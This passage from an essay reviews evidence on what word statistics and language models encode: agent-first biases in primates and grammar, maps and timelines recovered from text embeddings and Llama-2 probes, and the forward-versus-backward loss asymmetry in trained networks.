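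Two experiments on Guinea baboons, which shared an ancestor with humans about 30 million years ago, gave different results for agents and for collisions. In the first, Meewis and colleagues taught baboons and people to sort Michotte's films. Both species began by separating launches from films with both a delay and a gap, which 11 of 23 baboons managed. The researchers then added films with only a delay or only a gap. Half of the people had to learn a causal grouping, which put these with the other non-causal films and left the launches on their own. The rest had to group them with the launches. The visible differences were equally large in both arrangements, so the causal grouping should be easier only for someone who saw the launches as special. People learned it in 2.7 blocks of trials on average, compared with 8.0 for the other grouping. The five baboons in the key comparison took 24.7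 blocks for the causal grouping and 18.5 for the other, but the difference was not significant.

A sample of five baboons is too small to support strong conclusions, and some of them had found that pressing the same button every time earned a reward on three trials out of four. Knowing the word "cause" may also have helped the adults; 13 of the 39 mentioned causality when asked how they had sorted the films. But the infants' results suggest that words are not the whole explanation.

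In the other experiment, reported in *Agent Preference in Chasing Interactions in Guinea Baboons (Papio papio)*, Meewis, Fagot and colleagues trained 13 baboons to respond when one of two shapes in a chase changed colour. The baboons responded faster when the chaser changed than when the chased shape did, and neither the chaser's position nor its pattern of movement explained the difference. So the species gives priority to the agent in a chase, although it showed no sign of grouping collisions by cause in the collision experiment.

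Great apes show a similar contrast. In *Great apes generate goal-based action predictions*, 22 apes watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two objects. After the objects swapped places, the apes looked ahead to the same object in its new position. When a mechanical claw made the same movements, they made no prediction. *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans* (2025) reports that chimpanzees and humans made similar choices between the actors in helpful and harmful encounters. Primates evidently pay close attention to what other living things do, as one would expect of animals that live in groups and have predators. There is much less evidence that they understand physical events, such as a rock falling, equally well.

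### The order of words and gestures

If primates notice agents first, languages might also put agents first, and most do. The most common word orders are subject–object–verb, as in Japanese, and subject–verb–object, as in English. Grammars also tend to give agents the simplest marking, as when a language adds an ending to the object of a verb but not to its subject. A few languages, such as Äiwoo in Solomon Islands, put the patient first and the agent last.

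Word order alone cannot show where the tendency to put agents first came from, because speakers might just get used to it, but recordings of brain activity can help. About 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative voltage called the N400. It also appears when a listener has taken the first noun for the agent and the rest of the sentence shows that it was the patient. According to Wilson and colleagues, listeners make this assumption even where the grammar and usual patterns of their language count against it. Experience with those patterns therefore cannot easily explain the assumption.

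This finding also challenges the idea that text contains everything people inherited from evolution. Brocard and colleagues report that language models predict the brain responses better, across very different languages, when researchers add an agent preference to the models. The word statistics the models had learned apparently did not capture all of the listeners' bias. Some inherited biases may shape how people understand sentences without being fully reflected in the sentences themselves.

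Studying gestures is another way to avoid the effects of a particular language. In 2008, Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues asked speakers of English, Spanish, Chinese and Turkish to describe events using only their hands. Whatever order they used in speech, they mostly gestured the actor first, then the person or thing acted on, then the act. They used the same order when they rebuilt the events from pictures, without communicating with anyone. English speakers were therefore not copying English, which puts the verb in the middle. The order did not come from the events either, because when a woman twists a knob, the woman, the knob and the twisting are all visible together. A shared mental habit is the most likely explanation.

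But when people gesture about events in which either participant could be the actor, they tend to move the verb from the end to the middle. In *How Efficiency Shapes Human Language*, Gibson, Futrell and colleagues explain this by treating communication as a noisy channel, in which part of the message may get lost. Suppose a girl kicks a boy and the listener catches the verb but only one of the nouns. If the verb comes in the middle, "girl kicks" and "kicks boy" still show who did what. If it comes at the end, the listener gets "girl kicks" or "boy kicks" and cannot tell whether the noun is the kicker or the kicked. Languages with the verb at the end usually avoid this problem by marking the nouns to show their roles.

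Agent-first order gives a learner of text a clue to who started an event. This is causal information, but it is very general. It would let a learner work out that the girl did the kicking, but not whether the ball will roll or the window will break.

### Regularities without inherited knowledge

Some patterns that recur across languages need no inborn knowledge of what the words describe. The four words in a noun phrase such as "these two red vases" could come in 24 orders. Languages strongly favour orders that keep the adjective next to the noun, the number outside that pair and the demonstrative ("these") outside everything else. There are eight such orders, because each of these three words can go on either side of the noun. They include the English order and its reverse, the equivalent of "vases red two these".

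Linguists have proposed a single underlying structure to explain this. Culbertson, Schouwstra and Kirby (2020), in *From the world to word order*, argue that people could learn it from how objects and properties go together. They used texts from a wide range of languages to measure how strongly nouns are associated with the words that modify them, much as PMI does. Adjectives were the most closely tied to particular nouns, followed by numbers and then demonstratives. "Red" makes wine, hair or a sunset more likely, whereas "this" can go with almost any noun, so it does little to predict the noun. The favoured orders put the words most closely associated with the noun nearest to it.

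English speakers also preferred these orders when they improvised with gestures, though English may have influenced them, since it already uses one of the eight. The proposal assumes only that people have experience of objects and prefer to put together in speech what belongs together in thought. That preference may well have evolved, but people need not have inherited the knowledge that wine can be red. Linguists could measure such associations in text, which supports the content claim wherever the associations came from.

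Gibson and colleagues trace other regularities to the demands of communication. An efficient vocabulary conveys enough information without being too hard to learn. Swedish has separate words for all four grandparents, which prevents confusion but gives children more to remember than English does. Kinship vocabularies around the world are close to the best possible trade-off, where a vocabulary could not become more informative without becoming more complicated. This pattern can arise without people inheriting concepts such as "maternal grandmother".

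Several influences shape colour words. Researchers can measure how efficiently a colour word communicates by counting the yes-or-no questions a listener would still need to find the exact shade. The listener needs three questions if "red" leaves eight equally likely shades, and four if "blue" leaves sixteen. Across languages, people communicate warm colours such as red and yellow more efficiently than cool colours such as blue and green. Gibson and colleagues suggest that this is because objects tend to have warm colours and backgrounds cool ones, and people mostly talk about objects. Human eyes determine which shades look alike, the surroundings determine which are worth mentioning, and each society's needs affect how many colour words everyone knows. Finding the same colour pattern in every language would not by itself separate these causes.

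### Languages that do things differently

Claims about all languages rest on a small sample, because linguists have good grammars and dictionaries for fewer than one in ten of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. New descriptions regularly overturn supposed universals. Riau Indonesian, for example, uses neither a fixed word order nor case endings to show who did what to whom, so its speakers rely more on context.

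Even nouns and verbs may not be universal. On one analysis, Straits Salish, a language of the Pacific Northwest, has a single large class of words with meanings such as "sing", "be big" and "be a fish". To mention a fish as a participant, speakers say something like "the one that is a fish". If this analysis is right, Gärdenfors's explanation of word classes does not apply to every language. His more basic idea could still be right, because speakers still separate what happened from who took part, using position in the sentence instead of type of word.

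The line between things and stuff also varies across languages. In some languages, the word for a banana covers anything made of the banana plant, and speakers add another word, called a classifier, to pick out a single fruit. Babies who grow up with these languages presumably see separate objects as other babies do, but the grammar marks the separation with the classifier instead of the noun.

Researchers have also not settled on a list of event roles that languages could share. *Broadening the Agent Preference Hypothesis Through Experiencers* (2026) compares "Mary danced", "Mary stumbled" and "Mary had fun", in which Mary is an agent, a patient and an experiencer respectively. Psychologists have extensive evidence that people process agents and patients differently, but when the study began they had none for a separate experiencer role. The evolutionary case is therefore strongest for agents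 and patients, which are also the roles researchers have looked for in apes.

Exceptions like these are compatible with a weak inherited bias, but they rule out any simple copying of concepts from minds into grammar. Spatial language is the clearest evidence against such copying, because every animal has to navigate and core knowledge includes space. An English speaker might say that a book is to the left of the window. Speakers of a number of other languages would say that it is north of the window, and they tend to remember its location that way too. In a text-only model's training data, descriptions of ordinary rooms would therefore use compass directions if the text were in one of those languages, and "left" and "right" if it were in English.

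## Places and dates recovered from word counts and from language models

News reports, travel guides and histories name thousands of places, mostly without saying where they are. A report on a storm may mention Memphis and Nashville in one paragraph without giving the distance between them. But if writers mention nearby places together more often than distant ones, counts of how often place names appear together should reflect the distances, and anyone can check the results against an atlas.

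### Cities in the newspapers

Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tried to recover the locations of 50 large US cities from three mid-1990s newspapers, using three to five million words from each. In a sample of that size, most pairs of cities share too few paragraphs for direct counts to be useful, so the researchers used latent semantic analysis, a forerunner of word2vec. This method compresses a table of which words appear in which paragraphs into 300 numbers per word, so two cities can have similar numbers even if they never appear together. A second procedure then placed cities with similar numbers close together on a flat surface.

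The result was a rough map. One axis had a correlation of 0.61 with true longitude for the *Wall Street Journal* (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation) and about 0.3 for the other two papers. Correlations with latitude ran from 0.32 to 0.44. Newspaper stories often open with a city and its state, so Memphis and Nashville might have been placed close together just because both appear with the word "Tennessee". To check, Louwerse and Zwaan also counted city names within four or five words of each other in a trillion words of web text, and the correlations were again above 0.3. Twenty-eight students in Memphis did much better. They marked the cities on a sheet of paper with no borders, and the averages of the positions they marked had correlations of just over 0.8 with the real ones.

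Similarity also gives distances but not directions. A map turned upside down, with Seattle in the south-east, fits the counts just as well, so deciding which way is north requires outside knowledge.

The number of times a city's name appeared in the newspapers correlated with its population at between 0.61 and 0.85, compared with 0.51 for the students' guesses. The students' guesses matched the newspaper mentions (0.67 to 0.69) more closely than they matched the census. Boston and El Paso had similar populations in the figures the researchers used, about 574,000 and 515,000, but the *New York Times* sample mentioned Boston 1,679 times and El Paso 14 times. The students guessed 1.7 million for Boston and 384,000 for El Paso. Writers apparently mention a city more when it matters more to them, and the cities that matter more usually, but not always, have more people.

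### Scales for size and danger

A word has many properties, and the distance between two embeddings gives only their overall similarity. Dolphins and alligators are similar in size but not in how dangerous they are. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, found a simple way to separate such properties. They drew a line from "small" to "large" through the space of embeddings and looked at where each animal fell along it:

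size of a horse = **horse** · (**large** − **small**)

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the products. The researchers used three words at each end ("large", "big" and "huge" against "small", "little" and "tiny") and averaged the nine pairwise differences. Their embeddings came from co-occurrence in 42 billion words of web text. For comparison, 25 people rated each set of items on the same scales.

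Across 52 combinations of category and property, such as animals by danger or first names by gender, the median correlation with the human ratings was 0.47. Adjusting for disagreement among the raters raises it to 0.61. The method ordered pairs of items the same way as the raters about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The correlation was highest for first names by gender, at 0.94, and lowest for cities by cost, at −0.15. The method worked for danger in every category tested.

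Both ends of the scale are necessary. With only the "more" words, such as "large", the median correlation fell to 0.18, and with only the "less" words it fell to zero. Presumably "large" and "small" appear in mostly the same contexts, since writers use both for things that vary in size, and subtraction removes what they share.

This strongly supports the content claim, because the researchers fitted nothing to the ratings. They chose six words for each scale, and everything else came from the embeddings. In the later journal version, *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022), Grand, Blank and colleagues call what they recovered "world knowledge". But the size scale also matched people's ratings of mythological creatures. These creatures don't exist, so in that category the text can only have recorded what people say about them.

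### The world or the people describing it

Günther and Rinaldi (2022), in *Language statistics as a window into mental representations*, asked whether word counts reflect the world or people's ideas about it. They began with cases where people's ideas mostly match the world. In English, French, German and Italian, writers mention longer rivers and more populous cities and countries more often. The Vatican was an exception because it has very few inhabitants but is mentioned very often.

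The two psychologists then looked for a subject in which size and importance don't match, and chose the human body. The part of the brain that handles touch devotes far more space to some body parts than to others. Wilder Penfield and Edwin Boldrey mapped it by stimulating points on the brain's surface and noting where people felt a sensation. Drawings of the result, known as the sensory homunculus, show a man with enormous hands, lips and tongue. The tongue makes up about 0.16 per cent of the body's surface and the hip 4.3 per cent, but stimulation produced sensations in the tongue at nine times as many points as in the hip.

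The frequency of words for body parts rose with the number of touch points on each part, in the original four languages and then in 30 languages with more than four billion native speakers in total. It was unrelated to surface area. For example, "tongue" is a much more common word than "hip".

This result bears more directly on the origin claim than the city maps do, because people inherit their dense supply of touch receptors in the hands and tongue, but it is still modest evidence. The comparison used the same 20 body parts however many languages were included, so the result was about as statistically significant with 30 languages (p = 0.023) as with four (p = 0.022). "Eye" was the second most frequent word after "hand", although the eye takes up little of the touch map. The counts also include phrases such as "on the other hand". A simple explanation requires no link from brain map to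 vocabulary. People use their hands for nearly everything, and useful body parts may have both more receptors and more mentions.

Günther and Rinaldi show that word frequency follows relevance to people, not physical size, when the two differ. A learner who treated word counts as measurements of the world would badly misjudge the relative sizes of body parts.

### A map inside Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for the same information inside Llama-2, a family of large language models from Meta. They ran the names of 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures through the models and recorded the activations at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes on these activations to predict each place's latitude and longitude and each person's year of death. Four smaller datasets covered places in the United States, places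 in New York City, works of art and entertainment, and newspaper headlines.

They scored the probes with R², which compares a probe's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A probe scores 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than guessing the average, and below 0 if they are worse. On names that were not in the probe's training data, the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.91 for places and 0.84 for years of death. The smallest, with 7 billion, scored 0.88 and 0.79. Scores were lower for obscure places, and even the largest model scored only 0.36 for sites within New York City. Scores rose through the first half of each network's layers and then levelled off. Non-linear probes scored almost no higher than linear ones.

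Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that language models have the basic ingredients of a world model. But they wrote that the maps "do not constitute a dynamic causal world model". The idea that a causal model builds on these maps is a conjecture.

They also noted that their method could mislead if the activations record only which country each place is in, as a set of yes-or-no features. A probe could then learn to output a latitude of 46 degrees north whenever the feature for France is on, 36 for Japan, and so on. Its map would look convincing, but the coordinates would have come from the probe's training data, and the network would have supplied only each place's country.

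To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured the fraction of all places that the probe put closer to its true location than the probe put the place itself. Random guesses would score 0.5. The fraction rose from about 0.07 to between 0.16 and 0.17 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the networks encode position itself, since the networks could also have features for regions larger than a country. Leaving out a century of historical figures made hardly any difference, but adjacent centuries share names and vocabulary.

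The best evidence that a model uses any of this information comes from the 7-billion-parameter model, which has a neuron whose value tracks release dates. The researchers fixed the neuron at a series of values while the model completed a sentence saying that a well-known song, film or book "was written in 19". The most probable next digit, which gives the decade, changed in all three cases. This was a small test of one neuron, but it goes beyond showing that a probe can find a date.

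### Why the months form a circle

Next-token prediction doesn't obviously require a model to represent coordinates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains where they come from with a single assumption about word counts, that how much more often than chance two words co-occur depends only on the distance between the things they name. January and February would then have the same association as June and July, because both pairs are a month apart. This is close to true for months and for years in the English Wikipedia.

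When word2vec and similar programs compress the table of PMI values, they keep its strongest patterns. The four seasons are enough to show what those patterns look like. Suppose that each season has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.4 to its two neighbours and 0.1 to the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
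| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, because no season is special. Now take a pattern of four numbers, multiply each row of the table by it entry by entry, and add up the products. For a few patterns, called eigenvectors, this returns the same pattern multiplied by a constant, the eigenvalue. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) is one of them. The winter row gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, the spring row 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, the summer row 0.1 − 1 = −0.9 and the autumn row 0. So the table turns (1, 0, −1, 0) into (0.9, 0, −0.9, 0), and the eigenvalue is 0.9. There are four such patterns in all:

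| Pattern | Eigenvalue | Contrast |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9 | None (the same for every season) |
| 1, 0, −1, 0 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Winter against summer |
| 0, 1, 0, −1 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 | Spring against autumn |
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3 | Winter and summer against spring and autumn |

The embedding coordinates come from scaling each pattern to length one and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The pattern with eigenvalue 1.9 adds the same number to every season, so it does not separate them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 give each season two coordinates. Winter is at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The remaining pattern moves winter and summer 0.27 to one side of the circle's plane and spring and autumn 0.27 to the other.

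The patterns 1, 0, −1, 0 and 0, 1, 0, −1 are the cosine and the sine at quarter turns. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for any number of words evenly spaced on a repeating cycle, each principal direction of the embeddings is a wave if the words' co-occurrence depends only on their distance along the cycle. The waves come in sine and cosine pairs with equal eigenvalues. Slow waves have larger eigenvalues than fast ones because association fades smoothly with distance, so the months lie mainly on a circle, with ripples from the faster waves.

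Years do not repeat in a cycle, so their waves don't fit exactly into the interval and the curve has open ends. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced in two dimensions, so Karkada and colleagues had to calculate the patterns numerically. They again found patterns that vary slowly across the map.

The waves also explain why a linear probe can recover a date. A probe adds up the coordinates with different weights, and a sum of enough waves can approximate a quantity that rises in a straight line, such as the year. In the ideal case, doubling the number of dimensions halves the squared error of a probe for dates. Halving the error of a probe for places takes four times as many dimensions, because a map has two directions.

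The predictions matched embeddings that the researchers computed from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, and the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In the embeddings, "May" sits off the predicted circle because it is also a verb. Within Gemma's layers, it moves onto the circle when the sentence makes clear that it is a month. The curve of years also departs from the prediction, with kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles cover the wars that those years appear alongside unusual words.

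The circle of months remains even without the counts that seem to produce it. Karkada and colleagues set the table entry for every pair of months to the value expected by chance. They describe this as removing every sentence in which two months co-occur, which would have a similar effect. Embeddings of 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order, and the similarities between months were very close to their original values.

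They survive because other words also depend on the time of year. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" appear more with "August". Thousands of words show a slight seasonal pattern like this, whereas pairs of months account for only 144 of the table's 625 million entries. Embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the whole table, including the gap. Smaller embeddings can keep only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern is strong enough to fill the gap. In a smaller test, ten seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, but the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not.

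This matters for the content claim because it means that a fact can be in the statistics of text even if no sentence states it or puts the relevant words together. Gemma's activations have the same shapes, which suggests that they come from the same counts, but the proof covers only word embeddings, not large networks.

### The same probes without a language model

If word counts already contain maps and timelines, finding one inside Llama-2 may reveal little about the model. To measure how much it reveals, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis on the same 39,585 places and 37,539 people, using static embeddings instead of activations. Barenholtz represented each place or person by the average of the embeddings for the words in its name, with no further processing.

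Three widely used sets of embeddings gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, so simple averages of word vectors account for about half of the variation. Llama-2-7B reached 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death.

Averaging has an obvious handicap, because Paris in Texas and Paris in France share the word "Paris". Barenholtz therefore also tried entity vectors, which give each Wikipedia article its own list of numbers. A program computes the list from the words around links to the article and from the articles it shares links with. These vectors are static too, but each one belongs to a single place or person. They exist for 89 per cent of the places and 63 per cent of the people. On those items alone, the scores were:

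| | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, km | Order within countries, latitude / longitude | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 0.74 | 124 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 0.82 | 84 |

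By R², entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a smaller language model, on the coordinates and come close to Llama-2-7B on the dates. But R² squares the errors, so the worst misses get most of the weight. The language models locate an ordinary town much more accurately. The typical error of the entity vectors is about twice Pythia's and more than three times Llama's.

No method ordered places well within their own country, as the correlations in the fourth column show. A method can have a high R² without doing so, because always guessing the average position of places in the right country would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above Llama-2-7B's. Similarly, knowing only a person's century of death would give an R² of practically 1, and within centuries no method had a correlation above 0.14. The probes therefore mostly recover the right country or century, as Gurnee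 and Tegmark had feared.

In a further test, Barenholtz removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, and the R² for coordinates fell to about zero. But a new probe trained on what remained ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 and 0.53, better than the original probe. The original was presumably fitted mainly to differences between countries, which account for nearly all the variation. When Barenholtz also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2-7B therefore contains a fair amount of information about local geography that the averaged word vectors lack.

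The hardest test was to train a probe on four continents and evaluate it on the fifth. Every method failed, scoring below zero for both coordinates. When the Americas were held out, Llama's median error in longitude was more than 150 degrees. For held-out periods of history, the static vectors also scored below zero. Pythia and Llama did better, but their scores were still low, at 0.11 and 0.19.

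This failure need not conflict with Gurnee and Tegmark's result for single countries. Neighbouring countries help to place a missing country, but most of a missing continent has no such neighbours. The account of the months suggests another reason for the failure. If models represent position as waves, a weighted sum that approximates a straight line over one part of the world may bend elsewhere. A network might then contain a usable map that a linear probe cannot extend. This is speculation, but the failure could reflect a limit of the probes as well as of the models.

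To see what information the static probes could be using, Barenholtz looked for words whose embeddings were closest to the names of places far to the east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", western places to "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities, and southern places to "dengue" and "mozambican". None of these words describes a position, but British spelling is associated with the east because the British Empire left schools and newspapers there, and because the United States, in the west, uses different spellings.

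Barenholtz notes several limits to the comparison. It does not show that language models lack world models, because the tests cannot show whether their advantage comes from richer word associations or from something different in kind. The entity vectors also have an advantage because they start with the identity of each place, which a language model has to work out from the name, and because they come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the place names. The largest network in the comparison has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the models about which people make the strongest claims. Probes do not show whether a network uses the information, so the comparison does not address experiments such as the one with the date neuron.

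The dispute is about how to interpret language models, but the results on both sides support the content claim. The better static vectors recover places and dates, the more of that information must already be in the word counts. On learnability, the results show that a network trained on text can recover approximate positions and dates, and can do so more precisely than static vectors. The studies do not test whether the network could work out what would happen if something changed.

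### No one inherits knowledge of Paris

The recovered maps and timelines support the content claim but not the origin claim, because reports of the world and accumulated culture explain both. No one is born knowing where Paris is or what happened in 1800. The city is a little over two thousand years old, and the numbering of the years is a convention. Paris appears near Lyon on the maps because the two cities share a language, a government, a railway line and a good deal of news. People who died around 1800 appear close together on the timelines because they share wars, rulers and fashions.

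The waves in the embeddings follow from arithmetic on any table in which association depends only on distance. Karkada and colleagues mention a parallel in grid cells, neurons that track position in the brains of mammals, which fire in a pattern that a handful of waves could produce. The resemblance suggests that brains and embeddings arrive at similar solutions to similar regularities, not that one inherited its solution from the other. A defender of the origin claim might answer that people evolved to think spatially and therefore write about nearby things together, but an automatic log of which weather stations recorded the same storms would produce the same waves.

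*Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) goes further and argues that forming a geographical map does not strictly require a dedicated memory system for space. Word counts can also recover the geography of an invented place. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. J. R. R. Tolkien worked with maps and kept the journeys in the story consistent with them.

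Two other subjects in Barenholtz's study, pain and emotion, are closer to biology, since people evolved to feel pain and fear. Given a sentence about a painful situation and a closely matched control, averaged word vectors ranked the painful one higher 85 to 88 per cent of the time, compared with 91 to 100 per cent for 25 language models. The vectors also assigned stories to the right one of twelve emotions 41 to 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give about 8 per cent, although the instructions for writing the stories banned the name of the emotion. If people felt no pain, they would not write about it as they do, so evolution clearly contributed something here. But the vectors reflect the fact that knives, cuts and fingers appear in the same passages as pain. People could learn that association from experience, without any inherited understanding of how a knife cuts.

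People's mistakes about where places are could still reveal something about minds. Louwerse and Zwaan describe an older experiment in which people wrongly placed Reno, Nevada, east of San Diego, California. Most of Nevada lies east of California, and people seem to judge by the positions of the states. Probes that put every town near the middle of its country make the same kind of mistake. A text-based map that put Reno east of San Diego would match the human error. But the error might come from the text rather than from inherited ways of thinking, because writers often name a city together with its state.

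## Whether text has a direction in time, and whether causes set it

Counts that ignore word order are enough to draw a rough map, because the distance between Memphis and Nashville is the same in both directions. But causes and effects are not interchangeable, so a learner needs some sign of direction to tell which is which. The most obvious place to look for one is the order in which writers mention events.

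### Telling events in order

If someone writes that the shelf gave way, the plates fell and the dog ran off, the events probably happened in that order. But writers can also put the effect first, so annotators of causal relations need labels for both orders. *The Causal News Corpus* (2022) quotes a scheme that labels "It broke because it fell" as "reason" and "It fell, so it broke" as "result".

Writers often do not mark the cause. In Causal-TimeBank, a collection of news articles described in *Extracting Temporal and Causal Relations between Events* (2016), annotators marked 2,519 links in time between events but only 318 causal links. Explicit causes are more common in software requirements documents. *Causality in Requirements Artifacts* (2021) reports them in about 34 per cent of the annotated text, although the cause overlapped in time with its effect about as often as it preceded it.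 These counts do not measure how often writers mention the cause before the effect.

Even the rule that causes happen before their effects gives annotators trouble. *Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations* (2019) describes a program with this rule built in, and a news sentence that breaks it. Shares finished at a certain price before the market closed for the New Year, and the annotators had marked the closing as the cause, since the shares would not have "finished" if the market had stayed open. In another sentence, a woman prepares to host her first show, and the show counts as the cause of the preparation. (The plan to hold the show came earlier and is a more natural candidate, but the sentence does not mention a plan.)

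*Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021) tests whether language models of that time favoured chronological order. "After" at the start of a sentence puts the earlier event first, and so does "before" between two clauses. The models gave "after" a much higher probability than "before" at the start of a sentence, but between clauses they split about evenly. A general preference for chronological order should have appeared in both positions, so the result for "after" may partly reflect how often writers open sentences with it.

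### Event sequences from newspapers and weblogs

Researchers were extracting typical sequences of events from text long before large language models. In 2003, one team took frequent pairs of events from the opening paragraphs of news articles and assumed that the events happened in the order the text mentioned them. In 2008, Chambers and Jurafsky, in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains*, separated the question of which events belong together from the question of which comes first.

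To find events that belong together, Chambers and Jurafsky counted how often two verbs shared a participant in about a million news articles, then turned the counts into PMI scores. Plain co-occurrence might reveal that "push" goes with "fall". Tracking grammatical roles also shows that the object of "push" tends to be the subject of "fall", so the person who falls is usually the one who was pushed. Given that someone had pleaded, admitted something and been convicted, the best guess for a further event was that a court had sentenced the person.

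They tested the scores by removing one event at a time from 69 news stories. When the scores came from verbs that shared a participant, the missing verb ranked 1,160th on average out of about 9,000. When they came from all verbs in the same article, it ranked 1,826th. Neither is a good prediction, but the improvement means that text records more about events than just their topic.

Chambers and Jurafsky used a separate program to put the events in order. They trained it on articles in which people had labelled which events came before which, and it used clues such as verb tense. They then ran it on the million articles and counted how often it put each event before each other one. The true order of a story fit these counts better than a random order did 75 per cent of the time, and 89 per cent of the time for stories with at least ten ordered pairs of events. The articles therefore contained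 usable clues to order, but the program had learned to read them from human labels, whereas a language model has to learn without such labels.

Personal stories on weblogs also contain a good deal of information about everyday causes. *Open-domain Commonsense Reasoning Using Discourse Relations from a Corpus of Weblog Stories* (Gerber, Gordon and Sagae, 2010) extracted commonsense knowledge from a large collection of them. *Commonsense Causal Reasoning Using Millions of Personal Stories* (Gordon, Bejan and Sagae, 2011) used such stories to answer questions from a test called Choice of Plausible Alternatives. For example, if someone knocks on a neighbour's door, is the neighbour more likely to invite them in or to leave the house? The test has 1,000 questions with two options each, and people almost always agree on the answers (*SemEval 2012 Task 7*). The best method that Gordon and colleagues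 compared simply used the PMI between words in the cause and words in the effect.

This supports the content claim, especially because the people who wrote the test tried to make the wrong options hard to reject by association alone. It is weaker evidence about direction, because each question states whether the answer should be a cause or an effect, and PMI is symmetric. Asymmetric measures of association later did better on this test than symmetric ones, which suggests that word counts also contain some information about direction.

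### Why perfect prediction is equally hard both ways

Researchers can also look for a direction in text by training one language model to predict it forwards and another to predict it backwards. If both models predict as well as possible, their total losses must be equal, even if causes usually come before effects in the text.

The loss for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave it, so the loss for a whole text depends on the product of these probabilities. The chain rule of probability gives the same product in both directions. For a text of two words, a and b:

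P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b | a) = P(b) × P(a | b)

P(b | a) means the probability of b when a is already known. Suppose that a language has only three possible reports. "Dropped, broke" makes up half of them, "dropped, bounced" a quarter and "kicked, bounced" a quarter. With logarithms to base 2, the losses of perfect predictors are:

| Report | Forward loss, first word + last word | Backward loss, last word + first word |
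|---|---|---|
| Dropped, broke | 0.42 + 0.58 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Dropped, bounced | 0.42 + 1.58 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Kicked, bounced | 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

In this language the cause always comes first, yet the forward and backward predictors both have an average loss of 1.5 bits per report. They are uncertain at different points. Given "broke", the backward predictor assigns "dropped" a probability of 1, while the forward predictor, given "dropped", still divides its probability between more than one possible word. But their total losses are equal for every report, and the same is true of texts of any length.

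Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, noted this equality in 1951 and had people guess letters in both directions. He found backward guessing "subjectively much more difficult", although the scores were "only slightly poorer" (as recounted in Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler, 2024, *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*).

### The gap between trained networks

Real networks predict imperfectly, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found a small but persistent gap in loss in favour of forward prediction. They trained pairs of networks that differed only in whether they predicted the next token or the previous one. For networks with 405 million parameters and a context of 256 tokens, the final loss was 2.88 forwards and 2.902 backwards in English, and 2.788 forwards and 2.862 backwards in French. These losses use natural logarithms, so the forward network gave the actual tokens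 a probability about 2 per cent higher on average in English and about 8 per cent higher in French.

The gap was tiny or even reversed in the smallest networks, and it grew with size:

| Parameters | Extra backward loss, English | Extra backward loss, French |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 million | −0.33% | 0.15% |
| 13.7 million | 0.10% | 0.63% |
| 22.0 million | 0.11% | 1.49% |
| 55.6 million | 0.26% | 1.64% |
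| 162 million | 0.49% | 2.07% |
| 405 million | 0.76% | 2.65% |

The gap also grew as the researchers lengthened the context from 16 to 512 tokens, so relations between distant words seem to matter. Two older kinds of network showed the same gap once they were large enough. Software that splits text into tokens normally learns from text in its usual order, which could favour the forward network. To rule this out, the researchers reversed the French and Greek texts letter by letter and built new tokens from the reversed text, but the gap hardly changed.

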